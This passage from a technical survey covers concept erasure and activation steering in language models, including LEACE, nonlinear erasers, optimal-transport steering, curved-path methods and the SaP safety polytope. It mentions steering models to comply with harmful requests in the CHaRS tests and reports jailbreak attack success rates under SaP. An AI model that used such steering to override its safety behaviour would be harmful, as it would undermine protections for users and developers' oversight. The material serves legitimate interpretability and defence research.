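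Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. If the two classes are equally common, the rule "x > 2" classifies all of the first class and half of the second correctly, so its accuracy is 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a constant guess. The theorem still holds because the logistic loss heavily penalises the rule's confident mistake at −3. With the score x − 2, the average loss is 1.42, compared with 0.69 for the best constant guess.

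The guarantee also holds for only one distribution. If a developer computes the means and covariances from a sample, the erasure is exact on that sample, but class means can differ again on new data, especially data from another source. The theorem does not cover stacked classifiers either. Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can recover an erased concept if it is trained on the probabilities from a multiclass logistic regression.

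### Later layers as nonlinear readers

LEACE only makes the class means equal. If the classes also differ in their spread or in the correlations between features, some of that difference remains, and a network's later layers can use it. In the example above, a layer with two neurons is enough to make the concept linearly readable again, because ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x − 2) is 1 for −3 and 3, and 0 for −1 and 1. This counts against Belrose and colleagues' suggestion that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary for neural networks. They base it on the fact that interpretability researchers have found it useful to describe networks as storing features in linear subspaces.

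*Concept scrubbing* partly deals with this problem by applying LEACE at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE at the input to the first transformer block, apply it, run the block on the edited activations, and repeat for the next block. They work in this order because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so fitting all the edits on the original model might leave some of the concept in place. If a block makes a hidden concept linearly readable in its output, the next edit removes it.

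The researchers scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly encoded part of speech. The experiment could not show whether the model also used information that the scrubbing left behind. An orthogonal projection that also prevents any linear classifier from recovering part of speech raised the loss to 3.24, so part of the increase from any such edit may come from damage to other information.

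A block can also use a concept without making it linearly readable at the next edit. Suppose the concept c and an unrelated feature t each equal −1 or 1, with both values of t equally likely, and the block computes their product ct. The product averages zero whether c is −1 or 1, so the next application of LEACE does not remove it. A later layer that receives both t and ct can multiply them to recover c. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained with scrubbing in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

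Attention can also bring back an erased concept if the edit covers only some of the tokens. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) found in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that later attention to unedited tokens partly undid edits made in earlier blocks, so they edited the final layer instead.

Scrubbing can also fail numerically, because oblique projections can lengthen activations. In some models the activations grew until the network returned invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by averaging LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever the total variance would otherwise increase. Both matrices satisfy PC = 0, so any weighted average of them does too, and the linear guarantee still holds.

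### How much nonlinear classifiers recover

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) trained small neural networks to recover concepts after LEACE was applied. In GloVe, a set of word vectors, the networks could still tell male-biased from female-biased words 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent before erasure and 50 per cent by chance. On DIAL, a set of tweets labelled by dialect as a proxy for race, their accuracy fell only from 88.0 to 84.5 per cent, with chance again at 50 per cent.

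The results for Bias in Bios, again with BERT activations, also show the drawback of stronger erasure. The table gives the accuracy of neural networks trained on the edited activations. "Density matching" is a nonlinear eraser that Saillenfest and Lemberger apply after a linear one.

| Activations | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 768 dimensions | 99.4 | 80.0 |
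| After LEACE | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| Density matching, 250 dimensions kept | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Always guessing the commonest class | 53.5 | 33.5 |

LEACE had almost no side effects here, but it also gave almost no protection against new nonlinear classifiers trained on labelled, erased activations. The results show that the information is still there and easy to learn, but not that an existing language model uses it, because the model's later layers have had no such training. The new classifiers are the relevant threat when a developer releases erased representations to outsiders. Researchers who want to know what a model would do without the concept can't tell from these results.

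### Nonlinear erasers

Several methods map the activations into a larger set of nonlinear features and erase the concept linearly there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this guards against linear classifiers that use those features, but a classifier that combines them nonlinearly may still succeed. In the paper's tests on three datasets, classifiers could still predict the concept 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after erasure by the best earlier methods of any kind.

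The aim of density matching is to make the whole distribution of activations the same in each class, not just the mean. Saillenfest and Lemberger use gradient descent to learn an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and minimises the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the average similarity of activations within each class with the average similarity between classes. With a Gaussian similarity function, the true discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. When they kept 150 dimensions, applying a linear eraser first lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from 82.1 to 55.9 per cent.

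The method has no formal guarantee, because its search is not convex and it estimates the discrepancy from batches of data. When a concept is encoded nonlinearly, a projection can also remove other information along with it. In the one-dimensional example, it could only keep the activation or delete it. On DIAL, reducing accuracy on race to 57.2 per cent meant discarding 285 of 300 dimensions, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8 to 70.2 per cent.

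A nonlinear eraser can do better on the example by keeping the sign of x and discarding its size. The activation has four equally likely values, so it contains two bits, one of which is the concept. The sign preserves the other bit and carries no information about the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that once a concept A is completely erased, the most information that can remain about the activation X is H(X | A), the uncertainty about X when A is known. In the example this is one bit, so no eraser can do better than keeping the sign.

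The same work constructs erasers that reach this limit when the classes have the same list of probabilities assigned to different points, as they do here. If the lists differ, complete erasure is still possible but loses more information, and finding the best match between two distributions is NP-hard. These guarantees hold against any probe, linear or not, but they require a finite set of possible activations, no overlap between the classes, and exact knowledge of each class's distribution. For real embeddings, the distributions had to be estimated, and the guarantees do not cover errors in the estimates.

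Simai and colleagues try to reach the same limit by training. An encoder turns the activation into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept label. The training loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty for statistical dependence between the code and the concept. Since the decoder gets the concept separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. (Giving the decoder a different label changes the concept instead of erasing it, which is a form of steering.)

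Their theorem assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. It also requires two ideal conditions, perfect reconstruction and a code that is exactly independent of the concept. Because the code is independent of the concept, its information about the activation equals H(X | A) minus the uncertainty that remains when both code and concept are known. Perfect reconstruction makes that uncertainty zero, so the code contains as much information about the activation as any concept-free code can. The first assumption fails on Bias in Bios, where the proportion of women varies by profession. A simulation by Simai and colleagues suggests that moderate violations of it cause only a gradual loss of useful information.

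The method reduced gender accuracy to about 56 per cent on BERT activations from Bias in Bios and kept profession accuracy at about 74 per cent. At the same level of erasure, the method of Akbari and colleagues, which also minimises statistical dependence, kept profession accuracy at 56 per cent, or 61 per cent if it could use profession labels. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse. The loss of profession accuracy also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from activations of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model with only a mild loss when their method could use profession labels.

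Training did not achieve the two ideal conditions. Simai and colleagues tested independence on held-out tweets by shuffling the concept labels and checking whether the measured dependence exceeded chance. In samples of 5,000, the test rejected independence 13 times out of 20 on one task and 10 out of 20 on another, when about one rejection would be expected if the code were independent. It never rejected independence in samples of 1,000, so the remaining dependence is weak enough for a small test to miss. How often the concept can be recovered also depends on the classifier. On one DIAL task, a neural network recovered race from the code 52.9 per cent of the time, and a simple nearest-neighbour classifier did so 57.3 per cent of the time.

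Reconstruction errors matter most when the edited activations go back into a language model. The code has 512 numbers and cannot replace an activation, so the decoder must first turn it back into one. When Simai and colleagues put the decoded edits into Qwen2.5-7B at every step of text generation, perplexity, which is higher for less plausible text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructing the activations without changing the concept did similar damage.

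On real activations, none of these nonlinear methods has a guarantee comparable to LEACE's. The LEACE formula returns a map that satisfies the theorem's condition on the fitted data, which anyone can confirm by comparing the class means. The encoder-decoder theorem describes an ideal result that training may not reach, and no finite test can prove that a code is independent of a concept. A developer who relies on nonlinear erasure should therefore train several kinds of new classifier on its output, using as much labelled data as an attacker might have.

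Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is computationally intractable in general to erase a concept so that no nonlinear probe can recover it, without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case the activations could contain it in encrypted form.

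## Steering with a fixed vector or an affine map

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. Erasing a concept is often the wrong way to change behaviour. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model that can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic text might write more toxic text. Steering instead moves activations from the unwanted class towards the wanted one. The simplest method, *difference-in-means steering*, adds the same vector to every activation.

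### Computing and adding the vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common version called contrastive activation addition. Each example is a question with two possible answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the target behaviour. They shuffled the labels so that the vector would not simply encode the difference between the two letters. They ran the model on each question with each letter appended and recorded the activation at the letter in one layer. If hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for example i with and without the behaviour, the steering vector is

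v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

When the model answers a new question, the developer adds λv to the last token's activation in the same layer. A positive λ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative λ should weaken it. Tan and colleagues used values from −1.5 to 1.5. They tried every layer on validation data and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The method does not change the model's weights and requires one vector addition per steered token.

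### Steering as optimal transport

*Optimal transport* is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, where moving a point from x to y costs ‖x − y‖². For most pairs of distributions the answer has no formula. One exception is a pair of Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and invertible covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂. The best map is then affine, as Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, set out:

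T(x) = μ₂ + A(x − μ₁), with A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

If the covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the map is a translation:

T(x) = x + (μ₂ − μ₁)

This is difference-in-means steering with λ = 1.

To derive A, set both means to zero, which only removes a constant from the cost. A symmetric matrix A turns the covariance Σ₁ into AΣ₁A, so we need AΣ₁A = Σ₂. Multiplying by Σ₁^(1/2) on both sides gives

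(Σ₁^(1/2) A Σ₁^(1/2))² = Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2)

Taking the square root and then removing the outer factors gives the formula.

This map is also the cheapest. The expected cost is E‖x‖² + E‖y‖² − 2E[xᵀy]. The two distributions fix the first two terms, so the cheapest map is the one with the largest E[xᵀy]. For any x and y,

xᵀy ≤ ½xᵀAx + ½yᵀA⁻¹y

because the right side exceeds the left by ½‖A^(1/2)x − A^(−1/2)y‖². The average of the right side depends only on the two covariances, so it is the same for every map. The two sides are equal when y = Ax, and therefore no other map can do better.

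In one dimension, A is the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. Suppose the source is N(0, 1) and the target is N(4, 4), where the second number is the variance. Of the maps that produce the target distribution, T(x) = 4 + 2x has the smallest mean squared displacement, 17. The map 4 − 2x also produces it, but with a mean squared displacement of 25, because it sends points on the left to the far right. The translation 4 + x has a mean squared displacement of only 16, but it leaves the standard deviation at 1 when it should be 2. The mismatch is proportionally largest in the tails. About 2.3 per cent of the target distribution lies above 8, compared with only 0.003 per cent of the translated activations.

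### Matching averages or whole distributions

Singh and colleagues reach the same two maps without assuming that the activations are Gaussian. The translation is the affine map that changes the source class least, in mean squared distance, while giving it the same mean as the target class. The mean change has to be μ₂ − μ₁, and the mean squared change is at least the squared length of that vector, with equality when every activation moves by the same vector. If the map must also match the covariance, the best choice uses the matrix A above. The inequality used to derive A depends only on covariances, so it holds for distributions of any shape.

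The Gaussian assumption matters only for the further claim that the steered activations have the same distribution as the target. Matching the mean and covariance guarantees this if both distributions are Gaussian, but not in general. If half the source activations are at −1 and half at 1, the source again has mean 0 and variance 1. The map 4 + 2x sends them to 2 and 6, which have mean 4 and variance 4 as required. But the target N(4, 4) is a bell curve with its peak at 4, where there are no steered activations.

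The guarantee from each match depends on how the rest of the network uses the activation. If the means are equal, every linear function of the activation has the same average in both classes, which gives linear guardedness. If the covariances are also equal, the same is true of quadratic functions. For a general nonlinear function, such as the output of a later layer, the averages are guaranteed to match only if the full distributions are equal.

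An affine map can match better than a translation in theory but do worse in practice, because errors in the estimated covariances carry over into A. Covariances are as hard to estimate here as they are for linear probes, so Abdullaev and colleagues avoid using full ones. A translation ignores differences in spread but requires estimating only two means.

The theory also assumes that the map is applied only to source activations. During generation, the activations are unlabelled, and simple steering adds the vector to all of them, including those already typical of the target. In the one-dimensional example, adding 4 to such an activation moves it from 4 to 8. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in image generators, where linear steering against unsafe content often spoiled the images for harmless prompts. One of their remedies is to steer only when an activation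 falls inside an ellipsoid fitted to the unsafe examples. They compute the ellipsoid from the mean and covariance of those examples, so it works best when the examples are roughly Gaussian.

### Deleting or reversing a direction

Some steering methods change only the component of the activation h along the steering vector. If s is that vector scaled to length 1, the map h − (sᵀh)s deletes this component, and h − 2(sᵀh)s reverses it. Both maps are affine, so a developer can fold them into the model's weights without adding computation when the model runs.

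*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that deletion is the same as LEACE, the linear eraser that changes activations least, when the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Otherwise, deletion still makes the class means equal, but it can change the activations far more than necessary. Suppose the component along s averages 99 in one class and 101 in the other. Deletion moves a typical activation by about 100. Setting the component to 100 instead would hide the concept from linear classifiers just as well and move each class mean by only 1.

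The corrected version for reversal, LEACE-Switch, is the least-change affine map that reverses the sign of the covariance between the activations and the concept label. It swaps the class means only if the classes are equally common. Suppose 10 per cent of the examples are toxic and δ is the difference between the class means. The toxic mean then lies 0.9δ from the overall mean, and the non-toxic mean lies 0.1δ from it on the other side. Reversal moves the toxic mean to 0.9δ on the non-toxic side, nine times as far from the overall mean as the original non-toxic mean. It also moves the non-toxic examples to the toxic side, which a safety team would not want.

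MidSteer is a more general affine method that also handles one-way changes and concepts that together cover only part of the data. Gaintseva and colleagues report that both methods switched concepts in language models and image generators more reliably than ordinary steering did.

### Clusters and bent distributions

A single vector cannot help when different inputs need opposite shifts. Suppose half the source activations are at (0, 0) and should go to (4, 0), and the other half are at (0, 10) and should go to (−4, 10). Both the source and the target have mean (0, 5), so the steering vector is zero and no value of λ has any effect.

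An affine map can still solve this example. The map (x, y) → (x + 4 − 0.8y, y) sends both clusters exactly where they should go, and the covariance formula gives a similar map. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the formula sends the centres to about (3.6, 0.05) and (−3.6, 9.95).

Adding a third cluster at (0, 20), with its target at (4, 20), rules out every affine map. Affine maps send midpoints to midpoints, and the cluster at (0, 10) is halfway between the other two. An affine map that sends those two to their targets must therefore send the middle cluster to (4, 10), but its target is (−4, 10).

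Abdullaev and colleagues designed their method, CHaRS, for data of this kind. It treats each class as a mixture of Gaussians and works in three steps:

1. It divides the source and target activations into clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. It matches source clusters to target clusters by solving a small transport problem, in which the cost of a match is the squared distance between the cluster centres.
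3. It shifts each new activation by a weighted average of the vectors between matched centres, with more weight on source clusters that are close to the activation.

In the two-cluster example, suppose the weights fall off with distance as a Gaussian of width 5. For an activation at (0, 0), the correct shift then gets a weight of 0.88 and the opposite shift gets 0.12, so the activation moves 3.05 units instead of 4. An activation halfway between the clusters doesn't move at all.

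Exact optimal transport between Gaussian mixtures is often NP-hard to compute, so CHaRS allows only plans that pair up Gaussian components. This restriction turns the problem into a linear program and can only overstate the lowest transport cost. Abdullaev and colleagues then add a smoothing term and replace a single equal-covariance assumption with several local ones, one for each matched pair of clusters. After these last two steps, the direction of the error is no longer known.

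In the main test of CHaRS, researchers steered seven language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests. CHaRS succeeded more often than a single global vector on every model, by about 1 to 7 percentage points. Every model faced the same 104 requests, so the gains amount to between one and seven requests per model. Scores on general benchmarks were about the same for both methods. The gains across all seven models suggest a real but modest improvement. Since the comparison was with single-vector methods, it doesn't show whether one covariance-matching affine map would have done as well.

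In March 2026, Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared simpler and more flexible maps on artificial two-dimensional data. When the two classes were round Gaussians with different means, translation worked as well as a small neural network. In the variance-mismatch test, the source was a horizontal oval and the target was a vertical oval with the same centre, so translation did nothing. A second linear method, which rescales each axis separately, squashed the data into a thin strip. Only the neural network matched the target.

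They conclude that the task needs a rotation, which rescaling cannot provide. But if the ovals are Gaussian and aligned with the axes, rescaling solves the problem exactly. With standard deviations of 3 and 1 in the source and 1 and 3 in the target, the map (x/3, 3y) produces the target distribution and moves points a mean squared distance of 8. A quarter turn produces the same distribution with a mean squared distance of 20. The failure must therefore come from the way they fitted the rescaling.

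The crescent test is better evidence for nonlinear maps. It required mapping a curved band to a target without that curve. Rescaling shrank the band to the right size but left it bent, and no invertible affine map could have straightened it, because such maps send straight lines to straight lines. The neural network reshaped it correctly, but training that network is a nonconvex problem, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best map.

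### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs in 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as power-seeking and sycophancy. For each input, they measured the model's score for the answer that showed the behaviour minus its score for the other answer, and fitted a line to this difference as a function of λ. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

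In several datasets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes. The two models tested are now old, so the exact shares are weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that an average can hide inputs that move in the opposite direction. If half the inputs move by 3 and the other half by −1, the average effect is 1.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was labelled A, others when it was labelled B, even though the training examples were evenly split between the two. Balancing the training data removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but later layers can still respond differently to the same vector in different contexts. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on altered prompts too, though usually less well.

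In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these behaviour datasets and found two properties of the activations that predict how reliable steering is. The first is agreement between the training differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, measured by their cosine similarity to the steering vector. (The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) The second is how well the two classes separate along the line through their means. Steering was more reliable on datasets where either measure was high.

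Braun's explanation is that behaviours often have nonlinear representations that one direction approximates badly. The clusters above would produce this pattern, since their differences point in opposite directions. But noisy training pairs would also lower both measures, even if the behaviour had a good direction. Braun also found that vectors trained on seven types of prompt pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a behaviour need not have a single correct steering direction.

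### Do curved paths work better?

If activations lie on a curved surface, a straight line between two of them may pass through regions where activations do not normally occur. Several methods from 2026 follow the surface instead. To judge them, we need to know whether the curvature is in the activations or in the model fitted to them, and whether a simpler method would achieve the same gain.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the curvature directly. They trained several autoencoders, which compress an activation into a short code and decode it again. For 500 random pairs of activations per behaviour, they found the path between the two codes that is shortest after decoding. They divided its length by the straight-line distance between the codes. They treated a ratio of 1 as flat and found that many pairs had much higher ratios.

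The ratio of path length to straight-line distance can differ from 1 without any curvature, because the path length is in the units of the activations and the straight-line distance is in the units of the codes. Suppose the decoder is linear and sends (z₁, z₂) to (3z₁, z₂). Its output is a flat plane, yet the ratio is 3 for two codes that differ only in z₁ and 1 for two that differ only in z₂. Training sets the scale of the codes, so neither high ratios nor variation between pairs shows that the activations are curved. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would remove the mismatch in units. A ratio above 1 could still come from the autoencoder, so the result should also hold for other fitted models.

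The steering method instead computes polynomial features of the activations, reduces them to about 20 dimensions and adds a difference of class means there. It then maps the result back to an approximate activation, so a straight step in the reduced space becomes a curved one in the original space. Raval and colleagues compared this method with a single mean-difference vector on two small language models. The first four rows of the table give the percentage-point increase in the probability of the matching answer. The other rows give the increase in a trait score out of 100, assigned by a language model.

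| Target | Phi 3.5 mini, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
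| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On free-form text, it did better in three, worse in four and tied in one. The linear vector barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but had large effects on its free-form text, so the layer or strength may have suited one task and not the other. Steps of the same nominal size are also not equivalent in the two spaces. A fairer test would choose the layer and strength separately for each method and compare the methods at equal damage to the text. It would also include a covariance-matching affine map and a separate vector for each cluster. The per-cluster vectors are a serious rival because, when Raval and colleagues clustered the activations for corrigibility, each cluster's best vector differed substantially from the global one.

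They also tested both methods on artificial data lying on spheres. Linear steering performed about as well as the other method when curvature was low, but much worse when it was high. However, the spheres shrank as curvature rose, while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. The linear method may therefore have failed partly because its steps were too long for the smaller spheres.

The clearest evidence of real curvature comes from concepts with a known order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in weekday order. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages and replaced the model's activation with successive points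 along it. As the activation moved from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they instead moved the activation along a straight line between the same endpoints, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle the model sometimes ranked unrelated words above weekdays.

To score the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. Averaged over weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved paths scored 2.8 times better than straight ones. The score somewhat favours curved paths, because it uses the fitted output curve as the standard. But they also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, without using the activation curve as a guide. For weekdays, the paths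 they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The search covered only 32 dimensions chosen from the activations, but the first curve fit can't easily explain the agreement.

The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so a developer who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains nothing from the curve. The curve helps when the intermediate points matter, for instance when setting a quantity between two extremes. Even then, straight segments joining neighbouring days might do nearly as well as a smooth curve, and would be a stronger baseline than a single line across the loop.

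The curve also matters more over longer distances. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle, the arc between neighbouring days is 3 per cent longer than the straight line between them, while the arc between days three apart is 38 per cent longer.

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, found a similar pattern in a less orderly setting. They recorded activations from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while each played about 2,000 characters. They linked each character to its nearest neighbours, then steered between two characters along the shortest path through these links, smoothed into a curve. For the quarter of pairs with the lowest ratio of path length to straight-line distance, all the steering methods performed about equally well.

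The gains were in the top quarter. In Llama, consistency, measured by the similarity between a steered character's successive replies, rose from 0.58 with straight paths to 0.72 with curved ones. Rotating one activation towards the other, which avoids the shrinking that occurs midway along a straight path, reached only 0.60. Following the network without smoothing the path reached 0.67, so most of the gain in consistency came from passing through activations of real characters. Human raters also found the curved method's dialogue more natural, scoring it 3.82 out of 5 against 3.41. The curved method beat tougher baselines than those used for Curveball, but they did not include a covariance-matching affine map.

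Xu and colleagues suggest using the curved method when the ratio exceeds 1.2, which covers about 60 per cent of random pairs. That threshold will not transfer easily, because their path lengths count movement in rare directions as longer. This rescaling alone could push the ratio above or below 1, even on a flat sheet of data. Rescaling also made a difference when they tested how often each distance correctly identified which of two characters behaved more like a third. For Llama, ordinary distance was right 62.1 per cent of the time and the curved distance 68.2 per cent. Rescaling the space by its overall covariance, which keeps straight lines straight, was enough to reach 64.3 per cent.

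Paths through a network of points also zigzag, which makes them longer than straight lines even on flat data. The problem is worse when points are sparse, and Xu and colleagues had 2,000 points in a space they estimate to have 15 to 23 dimensions. They checked their method on artificial surfaces with known distances and showed that uneven sampling did not explain the differences in curvature. A further control would repeat the calculation on 2,000 points drawn from a single Gaussian with the same covariance. Any excess length would then come from the method, because the Gaussian data has no curved structure.

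### Predicting whether a fixed vector will work

Before steering, a developer can first check whether the activation differences in the training examples agree. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so each can be compared with it by cosine similarity. Because each difference is part of the average, even unrelated directions have a similarity of about 1/√n for n examples in a high-dimensional space, or 0.1 for 100 examples. Comparing the vector with differences from new examples removes this effect, so unrelated directions score about zero.

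If agreement is low, clustering the source activations can help explain why. If the vectors are consistent within clusters but differ between them, a method like CHaRS may be worth trying. If the differences are inconsistent within every cluster too, noisy examples may be the cause, and splitting them into smaller groups will make each vector even noisier. It also helps to compare the two classes' variances along the steering direction and other leading directions. Where the variances are similar, matching covariances adds little.

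*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test based on the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. The test measures how often the top-scoring word is already the correct answer, and it requires no training. Adding a vector to an activation shifts the model's output roughly toward the words that score highest when the output step is applied to the vector itself. The vector should therefore work best in layers where the concept already lines up with the right words.

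In all five models, the highest logit-lens accuracy in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 pairs of matched concepts. On Llama 8B, for example, the concept of continents had an accuracy of about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. For concepts about odd and even numbers, accuracy was below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Logit-lens accuracy also helped to choose the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, steering factual answers worked at late layers but had no effect at the middle layer, a common default.

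Billa also trains a small neural network to read the answer from each layer. If the network succeeds where the logit lens fails, Billa concludes that the concept is present in nonlinear form and needs a nonlinear steering method. That conclusion goes too far, because the logit lens is only one linear reading and another might work. If the network fails as well, Billa concludes that no steering method can work at that layer, but a different probe might still find the concept.

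The high correlations also depended on comparing similar tasks. Across five types of task that differed more from each other, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. All the tasks had one-word answers, so the test and the steering effect both depended on the score of the same word. The results therefore give little evidence about behaviours such as honesty, which develop over a whole reply.

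For those behaviours, the developer has to steer the model on new inputs and record the effect on each one, as Tan and colleagues did. The inputs should include the prompts expected in use and harmless prompts that steering should not affect. Even if steering moves none of 200 randomly chosen inputs the wrong way, it could still do so for as many as 1.5 per cent of the inputs they were drawn from, at 95 per cent confidence.

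## Steering by solving a constrained problem

A fixed steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, even activations that don't need to move. Several newer methods compute a separate change for each activation. Most set a condition on the steered activation, such as a probe score below a threshold, and look for the smallest change that satisfies it.

### The smallest change that meets one condition

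Suppose a linear probe with weights w classes an activation x as safe when wᵀx ≤ b. The smallest change that makes an activation h safe solves

minimise ‖x − h‖² subject to wᵀx ≤ b

This problem is convex and has a closed form:

x = h − max(0, wᵀh − b) · w/‖w‖²

If h is already safe, the formula leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, let e = wᵀh − b be the amount by which the score exceeds the limit. To make h safe, a change δ must lower the score by at least e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ can lower the score by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so its length must be at least e/‖w‖. The formula's change has exactly this length.

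For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 5 and h = (3, 4). The score is 25, which is 20 over the limit. The formula subtracts 20/25 of w from h and gives x = (0.6, 0.8), whose score is 5. The activation moves a distance of 4.

The answer depends on how we measure the size of the change. If we use the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate (the L1 distance), the smallest change alters only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight. Moving it from 4 to −1 gives an L1 distance of 5, compared with 5.6 for the previous answer. If we use δᵀMδ for a positive definite matrix M, the smallest change is −e·M⁻¹w/(wᵀM⁻¹w). With several linear conditions, there is usually no formula because meeting one can violate another, so we need a convex solver.

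In every case, the guarantee is that one layer's activation ends up on the safe side of the probe's boundary. It does not cover what the remaining layers do with that activation.

### SaP: a learned safe region

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses many linear conditions at once. Its method, SaP (Safety Polytope), learns a region bounded by flat faces that should contain the safe activations and exclude the unsafe ones. During training, a safe example must satisfy every condition and an unsafe example must break at least one. To defend against attacks, Chen, As and Krause trained on activations from layer 20 and labelled every token of a harmful reply as unsafe, including its harmless words.

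When an activation h falls outside the region, SaP aims to solve

minimise ‖x − h‖₁ subject to φₖᵀf(x) ≤ ξₖ for every face k

If f(x) were x, this would be a linear program. But SaP first passes the activation through an encoder, f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c), with 16,384 outputs, and the region is a polytope only in terms of those outputs. In the original activation space, the region is convex if the weights φₖ are all non-negative, because ReLU is convex, but the training loss doesn't require non-negative weights. Negative weights can make the region non-convex. Suppose the encoder turns a single number x into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a face has weights −1 and −1 and threshold −1. The condition is then |x| ≥ 1, so the safe set is two separate pieces with an unsafe gap between them.

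SaP does not enforce the constraint either. It takes 100 gradient steps on a loss equal to the distance moved plus a weighted penalty for each broken condition. In the L1 example above, each unit of movement adds 1 to the distance term and reduces the violation by 4. If the penalty weight is below ¼, the loss is lowest at the starting activation, which is 20 over the limit. With a larger weight, the minimum satisfies the constraint, but 100 steps may not reach it.

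For two of the three models tested, the loss also rewards satisfying conditions by a wider margin when they already hold. For Qwen2 1.5B, the weight on this reward is 5,000, compared with 10 for the penalty, so a step can lower the loss while increasing the violation of another condition. Chen and colleagues report how often attacks succeed but not how often the final activation lies inside the region. A developer could check this with little computation by evaluating the conditions again after the last step, and could refuse the request if any still fails.

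The measured results are still good. Steering lowered the average success rate of nine attack methods from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8 to about 3 per cent on Ministral 8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 per cent on Qwen2. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 0.1 points. But Chen and colleagues note that the steered Ministral model produced incoherent text under many attacks. Some of its apparent safety may therefore be an inability to answer, which MMLU would not detect because it contains only ordinary exam questions.

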